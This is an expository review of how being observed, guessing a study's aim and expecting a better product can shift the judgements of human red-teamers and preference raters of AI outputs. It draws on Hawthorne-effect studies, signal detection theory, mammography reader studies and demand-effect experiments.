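# How being observed affects the people who red-team and rate AI systems

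## What it means for a rater to be observed

Developers pay people to red-team AI systems and to label preferences between their outputs. In red-teaming, a person tries to make a system fail or produce something harmful, and often also rates the result. In preference labelling, a person reads two or more outputs written for the same request and records which one is better. That record is a preference label. A rater is anyone who judges AI outputs for pay or as a study participant, and a red-teamer is a rater whose job is to attack the system. Raters know that somebody keeps their answers, may check them and intends to use them. In routine use, people turn to the same system for their own purposes and have no duty to evaluate it. The observation effect is the difference between how a person judges an output when they know their judgement is observed and how they would judge the same output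 unobserved.

### Two shifts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI developer Anthropic ran its early red-teaming. The team recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Anthropic's written instructions asked workers to "make the AI behave badly". Anthropic also warned them about upsetting content, explained that the data would serve research on making AI models less harmful, and disclosed that it might publish the transcripts without names. Each worker then typed a short description of the planned attack and started a conversation. At every turn the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, but Anthropic did not define "harmful". After about four turns the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Five such conversations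 made one task, which paid between $7.50 and $9.50, and workers could finish at least two tasks an hour. They did not know which of several models they were attacking. After the data was collected, three other workers read each transcript in a sample of 1,000 and judged whether the attack had worked.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 38 of them manual and the rest automated. Engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the incentives included fixed payment, prize money and appeals to contribute to AI safety.

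The best-known account of preference labelling is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The researchers had flagged sensitive content and ranked outputs themselves, and they favoured candidates who agreed with them, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Contractors then went through onboarding, received written criteria and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. In a typical task, a contractor read a request written by someone else and ranked between four and nine outputs. The labelling screen displayed a running "Total time". *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes OpenAI's labellers on a different project as contractors paid by the hour.

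Suppose a contractor is rating two answers to a medical question: "A mole on my arm has got darker over two months. Is it cancer?" The first is blunt: probably not, most moles that change are harmless, but some are melanoma, so have a doctor look at it this week. The second runs to four paragraphs. It opens by stating that an AI cannot diagnose, lists several possible causes, adds that individual circumstances vary, and recommends near the end that the reader consider consulting a qualified professional. The contractor has to choose between them, and so, in effect, does the person with the mole, who wants to know whether to ring the surgery.

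### From a preference label to a trained system

A rater's choice affects more than the pair being compared, because developers use it in training. In the method of Ouyang and colleagues, a ranking of four outputs yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a winner and a loser. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each output a numerical score based on the request, so that winners tend to score higher than losers. The AI system then answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm changes the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the system drifts from where it started. OpenAI used about 31,000 requests and no human labels at this last stage, because the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments. If the contractors had favoured hedged answers, for whatever reason,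 the reward model could have learned to score hedging highly, and the system could have learned to hedge in answers that no rater ever read. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults, but that alone is no reason to blame observation. Red-teamers' choices can enter training in the same way, since Anthropic trained a model of harmlessness on its workers' picks of the more harmful reply.

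### The forms of observation

Logging is the most basic form of observation and is nearly universal. Ganguli and colleagues released a dataset that includes each transcript, the worker's description of the plan, the worker's own success rating, and an anonymous ID that links all of one worker's attacks.

Timing is nearly as common, and the limits can be tight. A rater of Google's AI products told the Guardian that the timer on her tasks had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response (quoted in the blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). Some firms also record the screen. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, tells its contractors that third-party software tracks their active time and takes a small number of screenshots an hour. Mercor says it does this to confirm that paid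 hours reflect real work and that the work is the contractor's own. Contractors start and stop the timer themselves, so they can hardly forget that it is running.

Other forms of observation check the judgement itself. A developer can slip in gold items, which have known answers, to see whether the rater gets them right. The rater may know about the test (an announced check) or not (a hidden check). Gold items suit questions of fact better than questions of preference because preference data usually has no true answer, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out. The paper treats monitoring by experts as the main method the industry currently uses. Developers can also compare raters with one another. According to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, OpenAI generally gave 5% of its ranking tasks to ten labelers each and looked at how often they agreed.

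A supervisor's review often has consequences for the rater. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project in which annotators marked personal information in text, a different task from choosing the better of two answers. In the production phase, reviewers checked 10–15% of the items using a rubric that only they could see, and each annotator received a quality score. Managers used such figures to decide whom to retrain, remove or give more tasks.

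Finally, a developer may require an explanation. Anthropic's red-teamers had to state their plan before they attacked. Similarly, a preference rater may have to write a sentence defending each choice, and may find "this answer recommends a professional" easier to write than "this one was clearer".

These forms of observation reward different things, so their effects are likely to differ in kind and size. A timer rewards speed, and screenshots reward being at the desk. A supervisor's review rewards choosing what the supervisor would have chosen, so the rater of the two mole answers has reason to wonder how cautious the supervisor is. Pay per completed set rewards volume. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused one template for attack after attack, and attributed this to the incentive to finish more tasks in less time.

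### The effect as a comparison

The definition compares one rater's choices in two conditions, with everything else kept the same. She sees the same two answers about the mole, with the same instructions, but in one condition she knows that a reviewer will read her choice, and in the other she believes that nobody will. If she picks the hedged answer in the first condition and the blunt one in the second, that difference is the observation effect for her and for this pair of answers.

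Researchers can't exactly compare how the same person would judge a pair of answers with and without observation, because the first judgment may influence the second. They can instead randomly assign raters to expect a review or not, then compare the group averages. In a hypothetical example, if 60 of 100 raters who expect a review choose the hedged answer, compared with 45 of 100 who expect none, the estimated average effect is 15 percentage points.

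Observation changes a rater's behaviour only if she believes she is or might be observed. A rumour of hidden gold items can therefore affect how she rates every item, including those nobody checks, but a log she doesn't know about has no effect. The unobserved condition is also somewhat idealised. OpenAI showed people who used InstructGPT models in its Playground (a web page for trying them out) a recurring notice that their data could be used for training. Many routine users therefore know that a company keeps what they type, so most practical comparisons are between more and less observation.

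In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a related distinction between raters' stable traits, such as background and beliefs, and changes within one rater as working conditions change. They argue that most research on why raters disagree has dealt with traits. They write about strain and distress rather than observation, and they offer a hypothesis without data. But the distinction also applies to observation, because an observation effect is a change within a person. Comparing two groups of raters will not reveal it if both work under the same surveillance.

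### What else separates a rater from a user

A paid rater and a patient at home may disagree about the mole answers for at least four reasons unrelated to being watched. The rater may guess what the study is for and answer accordingly (a demand effect), or may expect the system to make mistakes and so find them (an expectancy effect). The two people may also be doing different tasks, or may be different kinds of people.

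| Cause | How it could favour the hedged answer | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The rater fears that a reviewer will mark down a bold answer | Announce a review to some raters and not to others |
| Guessing the aim | The rater concludes that the researchers want caution | Keep observation the same and change the apparent purpose of the study |
| Expecting failures | The rater has heard that the system makes medical errors, and reads "probably not" as one | Show the same answer with different descriptions of the system's record |
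| A different task | The written criteria put avoiding harm first | Give the same raters different criteria |
| A different person | The rater is not the one with the mole | Give raters and patients the same task under the same observation |

In real evaluations these causes occur together. Anthropic's red-teamers knew their work was recorded, but they had also read that the purpose was to make AI less harmful, and they were looking for failures, a task no ordinary user performs. They were also an unusual group, since about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. If a red-teamer judged a transcript harmful and an ordinary user judged it harmless, we would learn very little about observation from the disagreement.

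The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors suggest how much the task alone might affect ratings. Contractors were to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, they could still prefer a much more helpful output that was slightly less truthful or harmless, except in "high stakes" domains such as medical advice. A conscientious contractor could therefore choose the blunt mole answer under the training instructions and the hedged answer under the evaluation instructions, with the same people watching in the same way. Feffer and colleagues found that the wording of instructions also predicted how often red-team attacks succeeded, but the attackers were AI models, so the result is at most a hint about people.

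OpenAI selected its contractors partly for how readily they noticed sensitive content, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. Who the raters are may not matter much for every judgement. A second group of contractors, who had not gone through the screening, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. But they were still contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler who only reads a request may misjudge what its author intended.

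### Why routine judgement is not the correct answer

The observed rater's choice may be better than the patient's. The patient may be tired or frightened, may stop reading at "probably not", and may be unable to tell a sound claim from a false one. The rater has criteria to work from and perhaps time to look things up, and the prospect of a review may be what makes her use them. If the blunt answer had contained a dangerous error, she might well have been the one to catch it. Observation is a clear gain if it makes raters better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones (their sensitivity), but not if it only lowers the amount of evidence they need before objecting (their threshold).

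Being paid and watched doesn't guarantee care either, as the 15-minute timer suggests. Some raters do work hard to put themselves in the user's place. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes one who worked on Google's AI answers and pictured someone in a car who had just learned they had bladder cancer and was searching for the text she was editing. But a real patient might have wanted something different from the one she imagined.

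Raters may also have no settled preference to reveal, whether or not they are observed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings of AI outputs are opinions people form on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, and that some express no opinion at all. Much of their support comes from older research on other kinds of judgement. In one classic survey study, people who answered the same political questions months apart gave answers that were close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality probably do draw on stable preferences. The choice between a blunt answer and a hedged one is less clear-cut, and a rater might choose differently on two occasions even if nobody was watching either time.

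The observation effect is therefore a difference between two judgements, and its size doesn't show which judgement is better. In the mole example, a dermatologist could provide a separate standard by checking whether each answer is accurate and would get the reader to a doctor in time. Often there is no such standard for questions of tone or of how much caution is too much. In those cases, a researcher can show that observation changed the labels, and in which direction, but not whether the change was an error.

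## How being watched changes effort and caution

The idea that people work differently when somebody is studying them is usually called the "Hawthorne effect", after a telephone-equipment factory outside Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers at the Hawthorne plant changed the lighting in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils of wire, and recorded how much the women produced. Textbooks later reported that output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights. The usual explanation is that the women were responding to the attention rather than the light.

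Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, checked this story against the original records, which most experts had believed lost. The engineers always changed the lamps on a Sunday, when the factory was closed, so workers first used the new lighting on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but it rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because the women produced very little on Saturdays. After adjusting for the day of the week, the weather, holidays and long-run trends, Levitt and List found no statistically significant response on the day of a change or the day after.

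A slower effect is harder to rule out. Even after those adjustments, output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them. That figure comes mostly from one room, where the experiments continued after the engineers had stopped them in the other two. But output also rose substantially in the other rooms during that period, and it fell in all three over the summer. When Levitt and List controlled for each room's month-to-month changes, the difference disappeared. The women may have responded gradually to being studied, or output in that room may have been rising for some other reason.

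Levitt and List also compared how output responded to artificial light and daylight. The women knew that the engineers controlled the lamps and heard about each change on the morning it took effect, whereas daylight varied naturally. Output followed artificial light slightly more closely than daylight, as one would expect if the women were reacting to the experiment. The effect was small, with a typical change in artificial light raising output by less than 1%. Izawa (2011) objects that the published version of this re-analysis glossed over critical details of the lighting experiments. That is a reason for caution about the re-analysis, but it doesn't show that the textbook account is correct.

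Even a large effect at Hawthorne would have told us little about judgement, because relays assembled per hour measure speed at manual work. A rater who gets through more pairs of answers when watched may be judging them better, worse or the same as before.

### One effect or several

Later researchers used the term "Hawthorne effect" for many different things. In *How people respond to evaluation*, the World Bank economist Jed Friedman writes that it has covered people's response to knowing they are observed, their response to taking part in a study at all, and their wish to please the experimenter. Researchers also use it to explain surprising results. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) describe their own trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both arms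 of the trial while public health data indicated a decrease, and they wondered whether the trial itself was responsible. The trial may have caused the rise, but an increase in both arms doesn't show whether observation was the reason.

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one from the health sciences. Some compared people who had filled in a questionnaire with people who had not, and others compared people who knew they were being watched or studied with people who did not. Twelve of the 19 found at least some statistically significant effect.

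McCambridge and colleagues pooled fourteen studies with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether somebody attended a screening test, and found an overall odds ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If half of unobserved people do something, an odds ratio of 1.17 implies that about 54% of observed people do it. The odds ratio was 1.21 in the eight studies of being observed or studied, but only 1.06 in the five randomised trials, which better rule out other explanations, and the interval for the trials included 1. Results varied so much between studies that the average describes few of them well. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect, and that the size of any effect probably depends heavily on what people are doing.

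In one study in the review, intensive care staff used antiseptic hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it when a nurse observed them covertly, and on 45% after the hospital announced the observation. In another, ten paediatricians prescribed antibiotics inappropriately in 46% of viral cases when unobserved and in 17% when researchers taped the consultation. The doctors and nurses presumably knew the right thing to do all along, but did it more often when they knew they were being observed.

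Obstetricians who estimate a baby's weight before birth can't see the answer, however hard they try. In one hospital, 67.9% of estimates fell within 10% of the true birth weight before a study of accuracy began, and 68.5% did once the obstetricians knew about the study. Academic peer review is even closer to an AI rater's work, since the reviewer reads a text and judges its quality. A randomised trial compared 149 peer reviewers who knew they were in a study with 316 who did not, and found no evidence that the quality of their reviews differed. Both groups knew that an editor would read their reviews, so the trial compared different levels of observation and had no unobserved group.

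A few studies suggest that observation changes whether people do what they know they should, but not how skilled they are. However, the studies differ in design as well as task, which makes them hard to compare. The hand-rub study compared two periods ten months apart, and the occasions for using the rub differed a good deal between them. McCambridge and colleagues note that the three studies of health professionals with control groups all found no effect.

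If the pattern holds for raters of AI outputs, observation should affect some parts of the job more than others. Reading a long answer to the end or looking up a doubtful claim is like using the hand rub, because the rater knows she should do it but may skip it when tired. Deciding whether "probably not" is too blunt a reply to a worried person with a changing mole takes judgment, more like estimating the baby's weight.

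The effect may also fade. In a study of outpatient clinics in the same review, patients reported care that was 13% better when researchers sat in on consultations, but quality fell back to its earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. Friedman draws a similar lesson from studies of teachers and health providers, who seem to get used to an observer rather quickly. A contractor who has labelled answers under the same activity log for months may hardly think about it. A score that decides whether she gets more work next week is harder to get used to, and studies of passive observers provide little evidence about that.

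### Telling effort from caution

A rater who flags more outputs as harmful when watched may have become more careful or merely more ready to object. Researchers can tell these changes apart using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain.

Suppose the rater's impression of how harmful each output is can be scored on a numerical scale. Harmless outputs score around 0 on average and harmful ones around 1.5. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap, and some harmless outputs score higher than some harmful ones. The rater flags every output that scores above her threshold. A flag is a hit if the output is harmful and a false alarm if it is harmless.

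Suppose a rater with a threshold of 1.0 flags 69% of harmful outputs and 16% of harmless ones. When a supervisor announces that he will review her work, she lowers the threshold to 0.5, so she needs less evidence to flag an output. She now flags 84% of harmful outputs, but also 31% of harmless ones. She is no better at telling the two kinds of output apart, because the average harmful output still looks 1.5 units worse to her than the average harmless one.

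Suppose instead that the announcement makes her put in more effort and read each output properly, so that harmful outputs now score around 2.0 on average while her threshold stays at 1.0. Her hits again rise to 84%, but her false alarms stay at 16%.

| Rater | Average score of harmful outputs | Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Flags per 10,000 outputs, if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
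| Unwatched | 1.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 16% | 1,640 |
| Watched and more cautious | 1.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 3,139 |
| Watched and more attentive | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 1,655 |

The cautious rater and the attentive one both catch 84% of harmful outputs, so a developer who looked only at those outputs could not tell the two raters apart. They differ in how they treat harmless outputs, which in practice make up most of the work. If 1% of outputs are harmful, lowering the threshold raises the share flagged from 16% to 31%. In a batch of 10,000, the cautious rater catches 15 more of the 100 harmful outputs than she did before, but wrongly flags about 1,480 more of the 9,900 harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if missing one harmful output is worse than raising 99 false alarms, which may well be true for instructions on making a nerve agent but surely isn't for an answer with a slightly curt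 tone.

Researchers can recover sensitivity from the two rates. They convert each rate into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations from the mean that cuts off that share of a normal distribution, and subtract one from the other:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

This gives 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5 for the unwatched rater, 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 for the cautious rater, and 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0 for the attentive rater. The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, and the researcher needs an independent way of knowing which outputs are harmful. Without one, the researcher can see only that the rater flagged more outputs.

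Observation can raise or lower a rater's threshold for flagging an output. A rater who expects trouble for every harmful output she lets through has reason to flag more, while one whose supervisor complains about needless flags has reason to flag less. In practice, effort and caution will often change together, since an announcement that raters are being watched can make them read more closely and flag more readily.

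Preference labels work similarly. When a rater compares the blunt mole answer with the hedged one, her threshold is how much better the blunt answer must seem before she chooses it. If she becomes more cautious, she will choose the hedged answer more often whether it is better or worse, but if she becomes more attentive, she should choose it more often only when it is better.

### Radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

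Radiologists who screen for breast cancer make a similar decision. They look at an X-ray of the breast (a mammogram) and either send the woman back to routine screening or recall her for more tests. Later examinations usually show whether she had cancer, so researchers can count hits and false alarms. They can also compare how a radiologist reads the same images in ordinary practice and in a study. In medical papers, the hit rate is called "sensitivity", and the share of healthy women who are not recalled is called "specificity". This section uses the terms from signal detection theory.

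In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had each read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of them had seen. Both sets contained more cancers than a normal screening population. The researchers compared the radiologists' recommendations in the laboratory with the original clinical decisions on the same images. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (*p* = .035) and differed less from one another there (*p* < .01). This is the opposite of what one might expect if being watched made experts more accurate.

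But the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than observation. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that the radiologists in the earlier study had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic. Mistakes in the laboratory, unlike those in the clinic, also could not harm a patient. And colleagues and auditors may look at radiologists' decisions at work, so the clinic is not free of observation.

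Soh and colleagues tried to keep more of these conditions the same. As a test, they had ten expert readers in New South Wales each reinterpret 200 mammograms from their own past clinical work. Some read in their usual clinic and some in a laboratory with the same kind of workstation. The readers didn't know the specific aim of the study or how many cancers each set contained.

This time, readers tended to perform better in the tests than in the clinic. A combined measure of accuracy was significantly higher in the tests for a few readers and significantly lower for none. The typical hit rate was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues considered whether the readers had used a stricter threshold in the clinic, where under national standards they were expected to recall no more than 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones. But a lower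 threshold in the tests should have produced more false alarms as well as more hits, and it did not. They could not rule out effects from the evaluators' scrutiny, the artificial setting or the larger number of cancers in the tests.

Another possible explanation is how the researchers chose the images. In five of the ten sets, half of the cancers were ones the reader had missed in the clinic, far more than a reader would normally miss. The other five sets held fewer missed cancers because the researchers could not find enough of them. Radiologists sometimes change their minds for no particular reason when they read the same image twice, so they would probably have caught some of the missed cancers the second time even under the same conditions.

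How common cancer is in a set of mammograms can by itself greatly change the share of cancers that radiologists catch. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, on the website HealthManagement, reports an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workflow over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, so half the cases they saw were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the ordinary workflow but only 12% of the same cancers in the session. People find more of what they are looking for when it is common, and a lower threshold for calling a case cancer could produce this result. A red-teamer who has spent the morning trying to provoke harmful answers is in much the same position as a radiologist in that session, whether or not anyone is watching.

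Where people do the work seems to matter less. *Radiologist Self-training* reports no significant difference in overall performance between 325 readings of mammogram test sets at workshops and 237 at radiologists' own workplaces. The readings came from 335 Australian radiologists, who knew in both places that they were taking a test. They were not randomly assigned to a location, so differences between the groups could have hidden an effect.

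Even when a test gives an accurate average, the people who do best on it can also differ from those who do best in practice. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, gave test sets to 83 American radiologists and compared each one's results with their record in practice. On sets with 15 cancers among roughly 110 cases, the correlation between a radiologist's hit rate on the test and in the clinic was at best 0.46, where 1 would mean that the test ranked the radiologists exactly as practice did. On sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. Developers who choose or dismiss raters by their scores on an obvious test therefore have reason to check whether those scores predict performance on ordinary batches, where harmful outputs, like cancers in the clinic, are usually much rarer.

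The mammography studies do not consistently show whether an evaluation setting raises or lowers accuracy. They also don't isolate the effect of observation, because the supposedly natural condition is a clinic, where work is also checked and mistakes have consequences. The comparison is still relevant to AI evaluation, where a rater in a study and a person at home also differ in what they expect to see and what happens if they are wrong.

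### Monitoring at work

Research on electronic performance monitoring comes closer to a rater's working day, with its timers and screenshots. Such monitoring uses technology to observe, record and analyse how employees do their jobs. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 independent samples covering 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that monitored workers reported more stress.

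How employers monitor workers also seems to matter. An early version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, links more transparent and less invasive monitoring to more positive worker attitudes. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance.

These findings count against the assumption that a firm gets better labels simply by recording its raters, but they don't show that monitoring has no effect on judgement. The average effect across jobs could be near zero because monitoring changes nothing, or because it helps some people and harms others. Performance can also be measured in different ways, so a rater who speeds up because of a timer and reads less carefully may score well on one measure and badly on another. Measures of output or overall performance cannot show whether her threshold for flagging has changed.

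Stress is a separate concern. A stressed rater might skim or choose whichever answer is easier to defend. But the meta-analysis covers employees in general, so applying its findings on stress to the quality of preference labels is a guess.

### Having to justify a judgement

Many raters know they may have to explain a choice to a reviewer, which is more demanding than having their work logged. Psychologists call this accountability, a form of observation in which the audience can respond. The classic experiments on accountability concern political opinions, criminal evidence and employee performance, not AI outputs.

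In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), Philip Tetlock asked people for their views on disputed political questions. Some expected to justify those views to another person. Those who knew that person's politics took the easy way to prepare and shifted their stated views towards that person's. Those who did not know thought about the question in a more complex way and took more account of opposing considerations.

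It also matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock gave people evidence about a murder case in different orders. People who felt no need to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Those who learned before reading that they would have to justify it largely avoided this mistake, but those who learned only afterwards did not, because they had already read the evidence carelessly.

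In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of this research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under rather special conditions. People have to know they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and must not know what the audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, be interested in how people reached their judgement, and have a legitimate reason for asking. But careful thought can still lead to worse judgements. Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (1989) that accountable people let irrelevant details weaken their predictions more than other people did, apparently because they tried to use all the information they had been given. A rater who carefully considers every sentence of a four-paragraph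 answer about a mole might likewise give it credit for sentences that don't help the patient.

Neal Mero and Stephan Motowidlo studied accountability in a rating task in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings* (1995). Students played managers and rated the performance of subordinates. Those who had to justify their ratings in writing rated more accurately. But raters also gave higher ratings when they had reason to think that higher ones were wanted.

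Analysing the reasons for a preference can change it, even without an audience to impress. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating them, some students analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others answered unrelated questions. The ratings of students who analysed their reasons had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the others. Wilson and Schooler argue that people focused on features that came easily to mind and were easy to put into words, then adjusted their liking to match, although those features had little to do with how good the jam was.

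Experts may not be the right standard for a student's taste in jam. The finding also shouldn't be extended to questions with a checkable answer, because a rater who has to say which sentence is false must at least find a false sentence. Judgements about tone or helpfulness are more like judgements about jam. Asking raters to justify these in writing may lead them to favour whatever is easy to name, such as the advice to see a professional, over a sense that the short answer was kinder.

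This research suggests that how a review affects the mole comparison depends largely on what the rater knows about the reviewer. If she has learned that he likes caution, she can pick the hedged answer and have her justification ready. If she knows only that he cares whether the advice is sound, and knew it before she started, she has more reason to check both answers. In real projects, raters know different amounts about their reviewers. OpenAI's contractors could question the researchers in a chat room, so they probably had a fair idea of the researchers' views. The annotators who marked personal information could not see their reviewers' rubric, though they might have inferred its contents from the items that were returned as wrong.

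When raters are watched, high agreement between them is ambiguous. They may agree more because they all read more carefully and notice the same faults, or because they have all learned what the reviewer prefers. In the second case, their agreement is weak evidence of what users would prefer.

### Direct evidence on raters of AI outputs

None of the studies above randomly assigned people rating AI outputs to watched and unwatched conditions. The two large reviews were very unlikely to include such an experiment, because McCambridge and colleagues last searched the literature in January 2012 and Ravid and colleagues studied monitoring across workplaces in general. Somebody may have run one since, and it would take a dedicated search to rule that out.

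The published accounts of Anthropic's red-teaming and OpenAI's preference labelling can't show how being watched changes effort or caution, because neither describes an unwatched group to compare with the paid workers.

The size and direction of the observation effect on AI ratings are unknown. Evidence from other occupations gives some support to the idea that observation makes people more likely, at least for a while, to take steps they already know they should take, but much less to the idea that it improves their judgment. Whether watched raters flag more or choose the hedged answer more often probably depends on which mistakes they expect the watcher to punish, so studies of nurses or radiologists cannot settle the question for a particular labelling project.

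## How raters respond to what they think the researchers want

A rater may lean towards one answer even when nobody will mark her down for choosing the other. If she thinks the researchers hope to show how careful their new model is, she may pick the more hedged of two answers about a mole to help them. This is called a demand effect, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Martin Orne.

### How participants work out what a study is for

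Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that people who join an experiment take on a role. An experimenter asked some acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, typically answered the same request with "Where?"

Orne's group looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. They gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits each, with 224 additions to do on every sheet, took away their watches and told them to keep working. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still tended to continue for several hours. Afterwards they said it must have been an endurance test or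 something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, and they show how readily people comply with instructions, not whether people change their opinions to suit a researcher.

Orne suggested that participants treat a study partly as a puzzle and try to work out its purpose from whatever they notice, including rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the instructions. The procedure itself can also reveal the purpose. Anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will realise that the researchers expect a change. Orne called these cues the "demand characteristics" of the experiment. An AI rater sees many such cues. For example, if the winning answer in every training example ends by recommending a doctor, she can infer that the developer likes caution.

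If a rater guesses that the researchers prefer hedged answers, her response depends on her own motives. Orne thought that most volunteers hoped to be useful, and noted how often they asked at the end whether they had ruined the experiment. A rater with this motive chooses the hedged answer. One who resents the researchers may choose the blunt answer to spite them, and one who wants to look responsible may choose the hedged answer whatever the researchers want. It is therefore hard to infer a rater's motive from a single choice. Orne also believed that people respond to cues about what researchers want largely without being conscious of it, so the rater may not know her motive either.

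In one of Orne's earlier studies, an effect appeared only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. That fits his theory, although some of them may have worked out the hypothesis from their own behaviour. Orne also suspected that subtle cues have the most influence, because people who see exactly what the experimenter wants may try especially hard to be honest.

### Pleasing the researcher and expecting a better product

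An expectancy effect can produce the same choice for a different reason. Suppose a rater has heard that the new model is safer than the old one. She may read "probably not, but have a doctor look at it this week" as sensible under the new model's name and reckless under the old one's. She prefers the new model's answer because it looks better to her, not because she wants to please anyone.

Raters may favour a model because they want to help the researchers or because they expect it to be better. A researcher could separate these effects by telling raters that independent reviewers preferred model A, but that the team running the study hopes model B will win. The wish to help would then push ratings towards B, and the expectation of quality would push them towards A. Ordinary projects rarely separate the two, because a developer who says "this is our new model" reveals which model it hopes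 will win and also gives raters a reason to expect that model to be better.

### The interviews in Bangalore

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, measured how far people favour a product they associate with the person asking about it. The product was a video player rather than an AI system. Two women interviewed 450 men in Bangalore: 250 auto rickshaw (three-wheeled taxi) drivers and 200 students at an elite scientific institute. One interviewer was a local who spoke Kannada, the drivers' language. The other was a white foreigner who had been in the city for about a month and needed a translator to talk to the drivers.

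In the first experiment, 200 men watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said she was trying to improve video players and one phone used "my new player". She then asked for an honest opinion on which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. She varied which phone came first.

Of the 200 men, 103 (about half) preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other and 56 said the two looked the same. Dell and colleagues' headline figure, that the men were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's product, is 103 divided by 41 and leaves out the 56 who saw no difference. When the foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through the translator, 35 chose her video and 7 chose the other, a ratio of five to one. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.3 in the other three groups. Each group had only 50 men, so chance could explain why the drivers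 responded so much more strongly to the foreigner.

In the second experiment, one phone played a visibly worse video, with a much lower resolution and half as many frames per second. Some men heard a script that didn't connect the interviewer with either phone. She told the others that the phone with the worse video used her player.

| Participants and script | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
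|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, neutral script | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer's player | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer's player | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, neutral script | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, foreign interviewer's player | 10 | 38 | 2 |

The 27 to 19 lead for the foreigner's worse video could be chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that drivers as a group preferred it. But the rise from 4 to 27 is far too large to be chance. The difference between the two interviewers was also statistically significant this time, though only barely (*p* = .049). A company that sent the foreigner would have concluded that drivers liked the worse player at least as much, while a company that sent her local colleague would have leaned towards the better one.

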